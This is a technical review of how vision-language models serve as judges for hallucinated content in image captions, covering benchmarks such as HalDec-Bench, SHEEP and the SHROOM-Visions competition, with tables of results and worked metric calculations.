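Span marking also locates the error. *SAVAA* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, prompts GPT-5-mini to list every hallucinated word in a response, including wrong colours, wrong counts and impossible actions. A word counts only if the image clearly contradicts it. A judge that follows this prompt would accept "Thailand" under a photograph of a generic tropical beach, but Mickus and colleagues treat it as an error. The prompt's wording therefore determines which definition of hallucination the score measures.

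Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HKD4VLM*, describe a competition that used multiple choice instead. For one caption about a building, the options were "slide-like structures", "white staircases", "green plants" and "no hallucination". Models can favour an option because of its position in the list, so their method also asks the question with the options in a different order.

In claim-by-claim checking, the evaluator splits the text into small statements and asks about each one. For the response "There are five apples and a banana", with three apples in the image, a judge might give these answers (the probabilities are invented):

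| Question | Probability of "yes" | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Are there apples? | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Are there five apples? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Is there a banana? | 0.03 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the judge flags two of the three claims. The evaluator can score the response by that share or by the mean of the three scores, 0.53. The evaluator can also trace the two errors to "five" and "banana".

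The result depends heavily on how the text is split into claims. If the evaluator extracts only the objects from "five apples", it never checks the number. Asking "Are there five apples?" checks it but shows the judge the false number. Asking "How many apples are there?" avoids that, but the evaluator then has to compare the open-ended answer with the text, which is easy for "three" and "five" and harder for "green apples" and "Bramleys". Longer texts are also more likely to be flagged wrongly. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, a caption with 20 correct claims has a 64% chance of at least one false flag.

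### Why checking might be easier, and why it might not

The main argument for checking is that the model isn't influenced by its own earlier words. A judge asked "Is there a sink?" has no half-written list of kitchen appliances to continue. It also has only one thing to look for, while a writer has to choose what to mention, in what order and in which words.

However, the judge processes the image through the same visual encoder whether it is writing or checking. If the encoder loses the number of apples, no question can recover it. A judge that shares its encoder with the generator may also share its mistakes. The judge may also simply accept what the text asserts. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, review evidence that models tend to go along with a prompt that presupposes something false about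 an image. A checking question can also presuppose something false, as "Does the sticker on the apple read GOLD?" does if the apple has no sticker.

### A model checks its own captions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities most directly, in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 random images from COCO, a collection of photographs with object labels, and used the labels to find objects that the captions mentioned but the images did not contain. They then asked the same model about each of these objects, for example "Is there a clock in the image?", and removed the object from the caption if the model answered "No".

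This reduced the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned from 14.3% to 9.3%. If the captions originally mentioned 1,000 objects, 143 would be hallucinated, and about 55 of those would have to be removed to bring the share down to 9.3%. On this estimate, the model recognised roughly 39% of the hallucinated objects it had written and confirmed the other 61%.

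Chen and colleagues asked only about hallucinated objects, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would have rejected a real one. A judge that answered "No" at random to 39% of all questions would have produced the same improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B is probably better than that, because it scores an F1 of 85.9 on POPE, a 2023 benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. The 39% comes from a much harder test than the average POPE question, because the objects in the captions had already misled the model once.

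The paper uses the gap to train the model. The method, called OSCAR, works as follows:

1. The model writes a caption sentence by sentence and samples several candidates for each next sentence.
2. For each candidate, the model receives the image and the question whether the sentence mentions objects that are not there. The probability of "No" becomes the sentence's reward.
3. The model completes the caption. A program extracts the objects and compares them with the dataset's labels. If the caption names an object outside the labels, it gets an outcome reward of zero. Otherwise the model rates its own caption from 0 to 10 for consistency, fluency and redundancy, and the reward is that rating divided by 10.
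4. A tree search passes the rewards back to the earlier sentences, so that a harmless-looking sentence loses value if it tends to lead to hallucinations later.
5. Training then makes the better captions and sentences more probable and the worse ones less so.

A candidate with a 0.7 probability of "No" and a quality rating of 8 would score 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 if its caption passes the check against the labels, and 0.7 if it fails. "Banana" would fail the check, but "five" would pass, because the question and the labels cover only which objects are present.

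After three rounds, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.0% to 27.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.8% to 5.4% for the 13B version. Part of the gain may come from the captions covering less. On the AMBER benchmark, the 7B model's captions covered 45.7% of the annotated content after training, down from 49.6%.

It's hard to say how much the model's own checking contributed to this. In a single round, the sentence reward without the tree search or the label check lowered the 49.0% only to 46.7%. The label check and the search together lowered it to 44.0%, and all three lowered it to 32.0%. The model's verdicts were clearly useful in combination with human labels, but they did little on their own in this ablation. A baseline that used the same detection reward with a simpler search did better than the reward alone, at 38.4%, so the contribution also seems to depend on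 how the training pairs are built.

### HalDec-Bench

HalDec-Bench, by Saito and colleagues, is the largest test of how well models score hallucinations in text they did not write. It contains about 104,000 sentences with human labels, 16,800 of them incorrect. Most of the sentences come from ten captioning models, including ShareGPT, LLaVA-NeXT, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which described photographs from COCO and the web collection CC12M. The rest are prompts for image generators, and a prompt counts as correct if the generated picture matches it. Annotators also marked which segment of each incorrect sentence was wrong and the type of error.

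Twenty-one models served as judges. Each received one sentence and the image and returned a score from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC, where 50 is chance, for some of the models.

| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | Llama-4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's | Average over eight captioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
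| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 69.6 | 54.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen-2 (7B) | 60.2 | 53.2 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 49.8 | 53.2 |

The best judges recognise many hallucinations that other models produce, but Qwen-2 performs close to chance. A model that makes few errors in its own writing doesn't necessarily judge well. GPT-4o produced far fewer errors than ShareGPT, but it scores below Llama-4 as a judge.

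All the strong judges do much worse on captions by the newest generators. Saito and colleagues argue that this is because the errors that remain when a captioner gets most things right are subtle. That is very likely part of the reason, but label noise could also contribute.

In the paper's own recheck of 539 sentences, 97% of the labels were right. Only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences are labelled "incorrect", so if 3% of labels were wrong at random, more than 40% of those "incorrect" sentences would be correct, and a perfect judge would reach an AUROC of only about 78. Suspected hallucinations were reviewed more strictly than other sentences, which should make the real effect smaller. The GPT-5 column also rests on only about 145 sentences labelled "incorrect", too few for differences of two or three points to mean much.

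Errors that researchers plant are easier to recognise. GPT-5-mini reached 94.6 on FOIL, where a rule swaps one word of a caption for a wrong one, and 92.4 on SugarCrepe, where a language model writes the false versions. It reached 69.7 on real captions by GPT-4o. A judge that passes a test with planted errors may miss most of the mistakes a good captioner makes.

Locating the error is even harder. Saito and colleagues gave judges only incorrect sentences, told them each contained an error, and asked them to mark it. They counted a marked span as right if the words it shared with the human span made up at least 30% of all the words covered by either span. By this lenient standard, the best judge, Llama-4 (400B), got 24.2% right on average, while GPT-4o mini got 22.5% and Qwen-2.5 (32B) 17.2%. Human annotators also disagree about where spans begin and end, so some of these failures are probably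 differences of convention.

The benchmark can also test the argument that a caption's earlier sentences pull a judge towards accepting the next one. If they do, showing them to the judge should lower its AUROC. For GPT-5-mini, adding the earlier sentences slightly lowered AUROC on CogVLM's captions, from 81.1 to 79.5, but slightly raised it on ShareGPT's, from 81.5 to 82.6. Llama-4 (109B) dropped from 77.2 to 73.5 on CogVLM's captions, but it also began to give answers that the software could not parse, which received a default score of 50.

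Saito and colleagues found that Llama-4 (400B) assigned higher probability to hallucinated sentences than to correct ones, to a similar degree whether it was given the right image or a random one. Yet when asked to state a score, the same model separated ShareGPT's correct and incorrect sentences with an AUROC of 81.1. For this model, then, asking explicitly reveals information that the likelihood of the text does not show.

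Judges still gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether correct or incorrect, even though they saw each sentence alone and had no information about its position. Opening sentences tend to describe the scene in general terms, and judges seem to favor that kind of sentence.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring helped Llama-4 (109B) on most captioners, by up to 3.6 points, but gave mixed results for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging over several sampled lines of reasoning was more dependable. With ten samples instead of one, the smaller Llama-4 rose from 71.1 to 75.0 on GPT-4o's captions. These prompted models also beat UniHD, a 2024 system in which a language model can call an object detector and a text reader. On GPT-4o's captions, UniHD scored 62.6, while Llama-4 (109B) scored 67.7 without tools.

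A mediocre judge can be good enough for filtering. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 (109B) scored highest, 5.0% of them were wrong, compared with 8.2% of all GPT-4o's sentences. Filtering this way suits a developer with enough captions to discard the other 80%, but not an auditor who has to assess one particular caption.

### When the text argues for itself

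Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested judges' tendency to accept what a text asserts. They gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation attached to the answer. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations.

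Without any explanation, the judges accepted most answers, rejecting on average 42.4% of the wrong ones and 23.3% of the right ones. Their verdicts were correct 58.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at telling wrong answers from right ones, rejecting 61.5% of the wrong answers and only 9.5% of the right ones. GPT-5.4 rejected the same share of right answers but only 35.4% of the wrong ones.

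Adding a plain justification lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average. The reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answer lowered it by 13.8 points. Texts built on 41 deliberate persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5 points, so ordinary supporting text misled judges about as much as attempts to manipulate them. A generic explanation had no such effect, and an explanation taken from a different question made judges more likely to reject the answer.

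Right answers also gained acceptance, so Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept. Let $C$ be the share of wrong answers it rejects, $I$ the share of right answers it rejects, and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$d' = z(C) - z(I), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(C) + z(I)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater readiness to accept. Without an explanation, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of right ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.58 and a $c$ of −0.53. With a plain justification, it rejected 17.7% of wrong answers and 4.8% of right ones, so $d'$ was 0.74 and $c$ was −1.30. Its discrimination did not get worse, but it accepted more than four fifths of the wrong answers. Across all the judges, there was a clear average shift in $c$ but no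 clear average change in $d'$.

This matters for how one reads HalDec-Bench, because its AUROC values would not register such a shift.

The effect did not appear in every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although Luna rejected fewer with explanations on a second set of questions, about objects in photographs. On that set, the 12 judges tested rejected 73.0% of wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with an explanation, and 50.3% with both an explanation and a red box around the object named in the wrong answer.

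The experiment also suggests that perception is not the only bottleneck. Cai and colleagues built a set of 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, and paired each with a wrong answer. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers, and 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them. So a judge can extract the right fact from the image and still approve a text that contradicts it, as the apples example was meant to illustrate.

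One remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself before giving a verdict. This raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to the explanations alone, and telling the judge to be conservative raised it by 25%. The results varied a lot between models. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but subtracted 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B.

Captions rarely come with a separate justification, but they do contain supporting detail. In "five apples, two of them partly hidden behind the bowl", the detail about the hidden apples helps explain the count. When Cai and colleagues merged answer and explanation into one free-form response, the explanation's effect on the ratings of wrong answers grew from about 0.14 to between 0.20 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a reason to check claims one at a time, without the sentences around them.

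### One false detail, everything else the same

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, run a test similar to swapping "five" for "three". They take a correct written solution to a question about an image, change one visual claim in it, and keep the rest fluent. A judge scores both versions with the same image, and succeeds if it scores the correct one higher.

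| Judge | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.64 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.48 |

Ties count as failures, so a value of 0.50 can be better than chance. If a judge gives both versions the same score in 40% of pairs, guessing on the rest would yield 0.30. A judge at 0.50 may therefore detect some errors, but often without changing its score. The values are also averages over four datasets of very different sizes, two of which have only 16 and 22 examples.

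Still, the gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash suggests recognition is improving quickly. Training for the task also seems to help, since VisualPRM-8B, a small model trained specifically to score reasoning steps, beats much larger general models.

Frontier models perform similarly on benchmarks for reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. Khanbayov and Kurban cite results from Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the strongest model picks the preferred response 75 to 80% of the time and humans pick it more than 90% of the time. In such benchmarks, the judge chooses the better of two responses. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the visually correct response is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge can do well by choosing the more fluent response without checking it against the image.

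### Which errors judges miss

In HalDec-Bench, judges most often miss errors of direction, such as saying a person faces left when they face right, and errors of number, such as the "five" in the apples example. Saito and colleagues found that judges consistently gave sentences with these errors higher scores than sentences with other kinds of error. But they compared only incorrect sentences. Judges may give high scores to all sentences about direction, including correct ones, in which case the problem would be leniency as much as poor vision.

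Errors in attributes, such as colour, texture or posture, are the most common type for many of the captioners. Judges do better on them than on counts, but there are so many that they can still make up a large share of the errors judges miss. In the examples Saito and colleagues examined, judges also made mistakes about objects' positions, the relationships between objects, and small details.

The closest figures for reading come from charts, where a judge usually has to read labels and values. Without explanations, the judges in Cai and colleagues' study rejected 43.8% of wrong answers about charts, 36.5% of those about medical images, and 50.9% of those about the hallucination-prone pictures. A chart question may also require counting or arithmetic, so the 43.8% doesn't measure reading alone.

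Jiang and colleagues separate reading from detecting objects more cleanly, though they test models that write answers instead of judging them. They made 800 images in which the requested text is illegible, the clock shows no valid time or the object is missing, and asked nine open models about them in increasingly forceful terms. Several models almost never claimed to see a missing object, however forceful the prompt, but readily invented text or times. Under the most forceful prompts, most models made up a time for nearly every unreadable clock. An auditor therefore has little reason to trust a judge's verdict on the word on an apple's sticker if the judge has been tested only on whether objects are present.

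## Do the scores hold for text written by people and by other models?

In the tests described so far, models wrote nearly all of the hallucinations, or researchers planted them in existing text. An auditor who receives a caption written by a person needs to know whether a judge works as well on human writing. The SHEEP dataset, released by Mickus and colleagues in August 2026, comes closest to testing this. It contains 20,000 responses to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models wrote 18,400 of them and people wrote the other 1,600. Three annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each response.

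Mickus and colleagues wanted to know whether benchmark makers could use human-written errors in place of model outputs, which soon go out of date. Their experiments are also relevant to the slightly different question of whether a judge can be trusted to score text by any author.

### How SHEEP was built

The questions and images come from two older collections. HaloQuest's questions are designed to provoke hallucinations, for instance by asking about something that isn't in the picture. VISaGE has images of things with unusual features, such as a cat with three legs. The models that generated the text were Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, and four models with 8 billion each: InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL.

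For each language, Mickus and colleagues drew 2,300 model responses at random, 460 from each generator. Random samples contain few misreadings and miscounts, so they also had Gemma 3 label all the responses and used its labels to select another 2,300 with a more balanced mix of errors.

The remaining 400 responses in each language are human-written. Writers answered 100 questions in each language. A model then translated each answer into the other three languages, and people checked and corrected the translations. So only 400 of the 1,600 human-written responses, 100 in each language, are originals, and the rest have passed through a model.

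The writers had instructions to imitate the style of language models, and could add formatting marks or a flattering opening line. Each answer had to contain an error that a reader could find from the image alone, and the writers were to use the four main error types equally often. The human part of SHEEP therefore tests judges on deliberate errors in prose that imitates a model's. Honest mistakes in a person's own style, such as a birdwatcher misidentifying a species in birdwatchers' vocabulary, may be much harder to judge.

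These data also contain almost no correct human text, so the problem of true but rare words like "Bramleys" hardly arises. Nobody can use the data to measure how often a judge would mark an accurate human caption as hallucinated.

### How far the annotators agree

Annotators agreed more about human-written errors than about those of models. For the presence of a hallucination, Mickus and colleagues use a version of Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With two possible answers, their version reduces to

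$$\alpha = 1 - 2D,$$

where $D$ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. Alpha was 0.57 for human-written responses, 0.46 for those that Gemma 3 preselected and 0.41 for random ones. Two annotators thus agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination about 79% of the time for human-written text and about 71% for random model text. When all the annotators of a response found a hallucination, their agreement on its type was 0.63 for human-written text and 0.43 for random responses.

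Among the model responses, alpha for presence varied about as much by generator as by language. It ranged from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL's text to 0.50 for Gemma 3's, and from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese.

Annotator agreement affects how accurate a judge appears. If annotators disagree about whether a remark is an error, even an excellent judge will contradict some of them. The writers were told to make one clear mistake, so a judge may score better on their text because the labels are less ambiguous, without being any better at evaluating human prose.

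Annotators agree much less on exactly which characters are hallucinated. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found that 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated in the training data, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. The annotators differed over whether to mark correct details that accompany a wrong claim, or true facts that are hard to verify from the image, such as the name of a place.

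In style, at least, the human-written text differs from the models' text no more than some models' text differs from that of other models. Mickus and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the author of a response from its short sequences of words and characters. It recognised human-written text with an F1 between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the language, so the human writers did not imitate the models perfectly. But it recognised Qwen3-VL's text about as easily, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.88. InternVL3's text was harder to recognise, at 0.43 to 0.50.

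### A prompted judge on six authors

Mickus and colleagues then used Gemma 3 to judge the random and human-written responses. It had to name the type of error in each response or answer that there was none. They counted an answer as correct if at least one annotator had given the same label.

| Author of the response | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.664 | 0.499 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.574 | 0.455 |
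| Gemma 3 (the judge itself) | 0.543 | 0.442 |
| InternVL3 | 0.532 | 0.401 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.485 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.459 | 0.427 |

Overall, the judge did better on human text than on text by any model, including its own. There were exceptions in two languages. In Italian, accuracy was 0.676 on LLaVA-NeXT's text and 0.650 on human text, and in Chinese, F1 was slightly higher on text by Gemma 3 and InternVL3 than on human text. The judge's performance on human text is therefore roughly at the upper end of its range on model text.

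I would not read much into the size of the lead, because the two kinds of text contain different shares of correct responses.

In the test data, annotators marked nothing in 1 to 5% of the human-written responses and in 30 to 48% of the random model responses. A judge that readily reports errors will therefore be right that there is an error in nearly all the human-written responses, but it will also report errors in many of the models' clean responses.

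The rule that one matching annotator is enough, however, probably helped the judge more on model text, because annotators disagreed more about it. If the three annotators label a response "none", "invention" and "mischaracterisation", three of the six possible answers count as correct, compared with only one when all three annotators agree.

Gemma 3 also reported fewer hallucinations in its own responses than in those of the other models. That may be leniency towards itself, or its text may really be cleaner, since it is more than three times the size of the other generators. One can estimate how much of each model's text the annotators marked from results that Mickus and colleagues give for a token-level detector. If the detector has accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$, the share of hallucinated tokens is

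$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1 + R/P - 2R}.$$

For the random responses, this gives about 10% for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, 12% for InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V, and 25% for LLaVA-NeXT. Gemma 3's text does seem to have one of the lowest hallucination rates, so the favourable scores it gives its own text are at least partly justified.

### Ten judges compared

A benchmark maker may care more about whether judges rank in the same order on human text as on model text than about how high their scores are. Mickus and colleagues tested ten judges from the Gemma 3, InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They computed an F1 score for each judge in each language, which gives 40 values for each source of text, and correlated the values for human text with those for each generator's text.

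Results on human text correlated with results on LLaVA-NeXT's text at 0.916, MiniCPM-V's at 0.867, Gemma 3's at 0.796, InternVL3's at 0.770 and Qwen3-VL's at 0.708. Mickus and colleagues conclude that human text yields the highest correlations. That is true on average, but not for every generator. Results on Qwen3-VL's text correlated more strongly with results on Gemma 3's text (0.769) and MiniCPM-V's (0.766) than with results on human text.

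These are high correlations, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A judge with 38 billion parameters will usually beat one with 2 billion whoever wrote the text, and differences between the languages can also raise or lower the values together. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore less useful than it looks to an auditor choosing between two similar judges. It also can't show that a threshold chosen for text by one author suits text by another.

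### Internal signals on other authors' text

To test internal signals, Mickus and colleagues adapted HalluShift++, a detector that combines features of confidence, layer agreement and attention. They ran LLaVA-NeXT over every response in a teacher-forced pass and trained a small neural network to label each token. The adapted version also records the probability LLaVA-NeXT gives to each token in the text. This matters for scoring text LLaVA-NeXT did not write, because the detector can then pick up cases where the text has "five" but LLaVA-NeXT would predict "three".

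The table gives the F1 for identifying the type of error and for the simpler task of classifying text as hallucinated or not. For the models, it combines random and preselected responses.

| Author of the response | F1, with types | F1, two-way |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.203 | 0.401 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (the reader itself) | 0.212 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.221 | 0.327 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.195 | 0.312 |
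| Gemma 3 | 0.189 | 0.324 |
| InternVL3 | 0.186 | 0.336 |

The detector did no worse on human text here either, though it is weak on text from every source. In the two-way version, it flagged 85% of the hallucinated tokens in human text, but only 26% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated.

LLaVA-NeXT scores higher on its own text in the two-way column, but the higher error rate in that text could account for most or all of this apparent advantage. The gap is even wider on the random responses, where F1 is 0.398 for its own text and 0.248 to 0.280 for the other models'. F1 rises with the share of hallucinated tokens, $\pi$. A detector that flags every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. With the estimated shares, that is 0.40 for LLaVA-NeXT's random responses and 0.18 to 0.21 for the others. The estimates are rough, and the HalluShift++ results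 imply somewhat lower shares overall.

The human-written items are only in the test data, so the network was presumably trained on LLaVA-NeXT's states as it read responses from all five models. The result is therefore relevant to an auditor who has labelled text from several generators. It doesn't show how a probe would perform if it were trained only on a model's states while that model was writing.

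Mickus and colleagues also tested EUQ, a method based on evidential uncertainty. It draws its evidence from the features that enter the model's output layer, which converts them into word scores. It splits the features' contributions into evidence for and against, then combines these into one value for conflict and one for ignorance. The method needs no training, only thresholds from a calibration set.

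Its F1 was 0.238 on human text and 0.197 on random model responses, well below the two-way HalluShift++. Its precision on human text was 0.267, compared with about 0.20 for flagging tokens at random. The theory's two quantities, which are meant to distinguish unfamiliar words from false ones, barely detected hallucinations in this experiment.

Thresholds for the HalluShift++ classifier carried over well to text by other authors, except for those set on LLaVA-NeXT's own text. Mickus and colleagues found that a threshold set on Qwen3-VL's text raised F1 on human text by 0.070, slightly more than the 0.064 gain from a threshold set on human text.

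### The SHROOM-Visions competition

SHROOM-Visions, the competition that Vázquez and colleagues ran on SHEEP, tested many more methods. The 27 teams received about 15,200 labelled model responses for training. The test set had about 4,900 responses, including all the human-written ones. Teams that trained a detector therefore trained it only on errors made by five models, with no examples of human errors.

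The organisers scored each response in three ways. The first, Corr, is the Spearman correlation, across the characters of the response, between the system's probability that a character is hallucinated and the share of annotators who marked it. A system scores higher when it gives higher probabilities to the characters that more annotators marked. The labelled version computes this correlation separately for each type of error and averages the results, so the system must also identify the type of error correctly.

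The third measure, intersection over union (IoU), ignores confidence. It divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, illustrate the task with the sentence about five apples and a banana. Suppose the annotators mark "five" and "a banana" (12 characters), and a system marks "five apples" and "banana" (17 characters). Both marked 10 of the same characters, and 19 were marked by at least one of them, so the IoU is 10/19, or about 0.53, even though the system found both errors.

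The best scores, averaged over the four languages, were 0.58 for Corr, 0.46 for labelled Corr and 0.51 for IoU. These match the averages of the winning scores in each language, so they don't all come from one system. The committee of judges entered by Ehsan and colleagues came first in French, Italian and Chinese on both correlation measures, and averaged 0.57, 0.46 and 0.49 over the four languages.

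On Vázquez and colleagues' leaderboard, the committee's Corr for Chinese was 0.608, although they write that no system exceeded 0.6 in any language or on any measure. The committee's Corr was 0.691 on the human-written part of the Chinese test set.

People don't do obviously better than an IoU of 0.51. Two annotators' marks on the same model response had an average IoU of 0.35 in English and 0.43 in Italian and Chinese. The comparison is loose, because the competition counts a character as hallucinated if any of the three annotators marked it. Still, much of the gap between 0.51 and 1 must come from people disagreeing about what to mark.

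### Credit for marking nothing

If no annotator marked anything in a response, all three measures give a system 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. The score of a baseline that never marks anything therefore equals the share of responses that annotators left unmarked, which is 0.155 for the English test set and 0.255 for the Chinese one.

The rule is reasonable, since a detector should not flag correct text, but it makes scores on different authors' text hard to compare. The do-nothing baseline gets 0.296 on the random English responses and 0.013 on the human-written ones. On the random Chinese responses it gets 0.480, and the best system's IoU was only 0.579.

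It also hides how well a system finds errors. The committee's Corr on random English responses was 0.440. Its average on the responses with errors could be anywhere from 0.20, if it left every unmarked response blank and earned 0.296 for doing so, to 0.63, if it wrongly marked something in all of them. On the human-written responses, where blanks hardly affect the score, that average must lie between 0.68 and 0.69. This system therefore located people's errors better than models' errors, since even 0.63 is below that range.

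Systems tended to leave too many responses unmarked. Across all languages, they marked nothing in 34.9% of the responses, compared with 18.5% for the annotators. Vázquez and colleagues suggest adding a separate measure for this.

### Which kinds of system carry over to human text

The table shows Corr for different kinds of English entries. Teams could submit several systems, so a short description may not exactly match a team's best entry.

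| Entry | Kind of system | Human-written | Random model responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| vroom-vroom (Ehsan and colleagues) | Committee of mostly fine-tuned judges | 0.684 | 0.440 |
| TÜRKSAT | Fine-tuned models trained partly on judges' verdicts | 0.646 | 0.492 |
| eye-be-am | Prompted judge, no training | 0.562 | 0.419 |
| champ | Probe with some fine-tuning of the model | 0.562 | 0.428 |
| caml | Classifier on one layer of an unmodified model | 0.512 | 0.393 |
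| USP | Text only | 0.373 | 0.338 |
| L1cache | Text only | 0.297 | 0.436 |
| CPS Lab | Linear probe on an unmodified model | 0.271 | 0.345 |
| Baseline | Marks nothing | 0.013 | 0.296 |

L1cache, which does not use the image, scores nearly as high on random model responses as the committee that won in three of the four languages, but less than half as high as the committee on human-written text. Someone who tested detectors with these measures only on random model responses could easily conclude that the image hardly matters.

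Text-only systems still do much better on human text than the baseline. The writers had to put an error into every answer, often a number or a quotation from a sign, and a classifier can learn that such details are risky without knowing whether they are right. (The overview describes a stronger entry, dynamos, as a text classifier in one place and as having moved on to a vision-language model in another, so its results don't show what text alone can achieve.)

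Fine-tuned judges were the strongest group, although they had trained only on text written by models. Prompting without training did nearly as well as many of them and better than some. Probes varied the most. A simple linear probe did worse on human text than a text-only system, while caml's classifier on a single middle layer of a 4-billion-parameter model did well.

Ehsan and colleagues compared several approaches on the same held-out part of the training set, which contains only model responses. The figures below are averages over the four languages.

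| Method | Corr | Labelled Corr | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of five judges | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Probe on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4, prompted with six examples | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning Gemma 4 improved its labels and confidence more than its choice of characters to mark. Such training probably teaches a judge, in part, how these annotators name errors and how often they agree, which wouldn't help an auditor who defines hallucination differently.

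The probe read the model's internal states after a prompt that told the model to act as a hallucination detector and listed the types of error. This differs from having the model imitate the original writer, and it is a natural way to score text the model did not write. The probe needs one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, while the committee needs five passes through large models. But Ehsan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their probes detect hallucination or rely on surface features of the language.

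In their committee, four fine-tuned judges from different model families and one prompted judge each flag characters in the response. The system keeps the characters that at least two judges flag, and sets the probability to the sum of those judges' confidences divided by five. Characters flagged by more judges had also been marked by more of the three annotators, from an average of 0.11 annotators for characters that no judge flagged to 2.07 for characters that all five flagged.

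Yet most characters received no votes from the judges, so the small average number of human marks on them adds up. Based on the character counts that Ehsan and colleagues report, about 45% of the annotators' marks fell on characters that no judge flagged, and about 30% on characters that at least two judges flagged. Many of the missed marks come from a single annotator and may not be clear errors. But an auditor who treats an unflagged passage as verified would miss a large share of what people object to.

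Because a model's state at "five" can't depend on later words, Kulakov and colleagues put the response into the prompt twice and read the states from the second copy, where each state can depend on the whole first copy. On held-out English responses with hallucinations, the IoU was 0.294 with two copies and 0.235 with one. When correct responses were included, the difference was only 0.009, about the size of the variation between training runs.

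Their thresholds also carried over between languages quite well. Using the English settings lowered IoU by 0.032 in French, 0.014 in Chinese and 0.002 in Italian. The system discarded spans shorter than three characters, which did not suit Chinese because a single Chinese character can be a whole wrong word.

Results on a small development set can be misleading. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, compared a prompted judge with 72 billion parameters and a fine-tuned one with 7 billion. On 50 English examples, their IoU was almost the same (0.513 and 0.509), but their confidence differed sharply. The large judge gave 98.8% of its spans the highest confidence level, while the small one gave 93.9% the lowest. The combined system scored only 0.315 on the test set.

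The results by subset suggest that the human-written items did not cause the fall, although Athar and colleagues mention them as a possible reason. Their system's IoU was 0.394 on human-written text, 0.302 on random responses and 0.252 on preselected ones, so the human text raised its average. Two other possible reasons are that the sample of 50 was very small and that the submitted combination differed from both judges the team had tested on it.

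### Counting errors look easier here

In HalDec-Bench, judges were especially lenient towards sentences with wrong numbers, but in SHROOM-Visions, systems located miscounts better than any other type of hallucination. Averaged over all entries, the F1 for finding miscounted spans was 0.27 to 0.35, depending on the language, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for inventions. Ehsan and colleagues' committee did best on misread text (Corr 0.55), followed by counts (0.44), and worst among the four main types on mischaracterisation (0.36).

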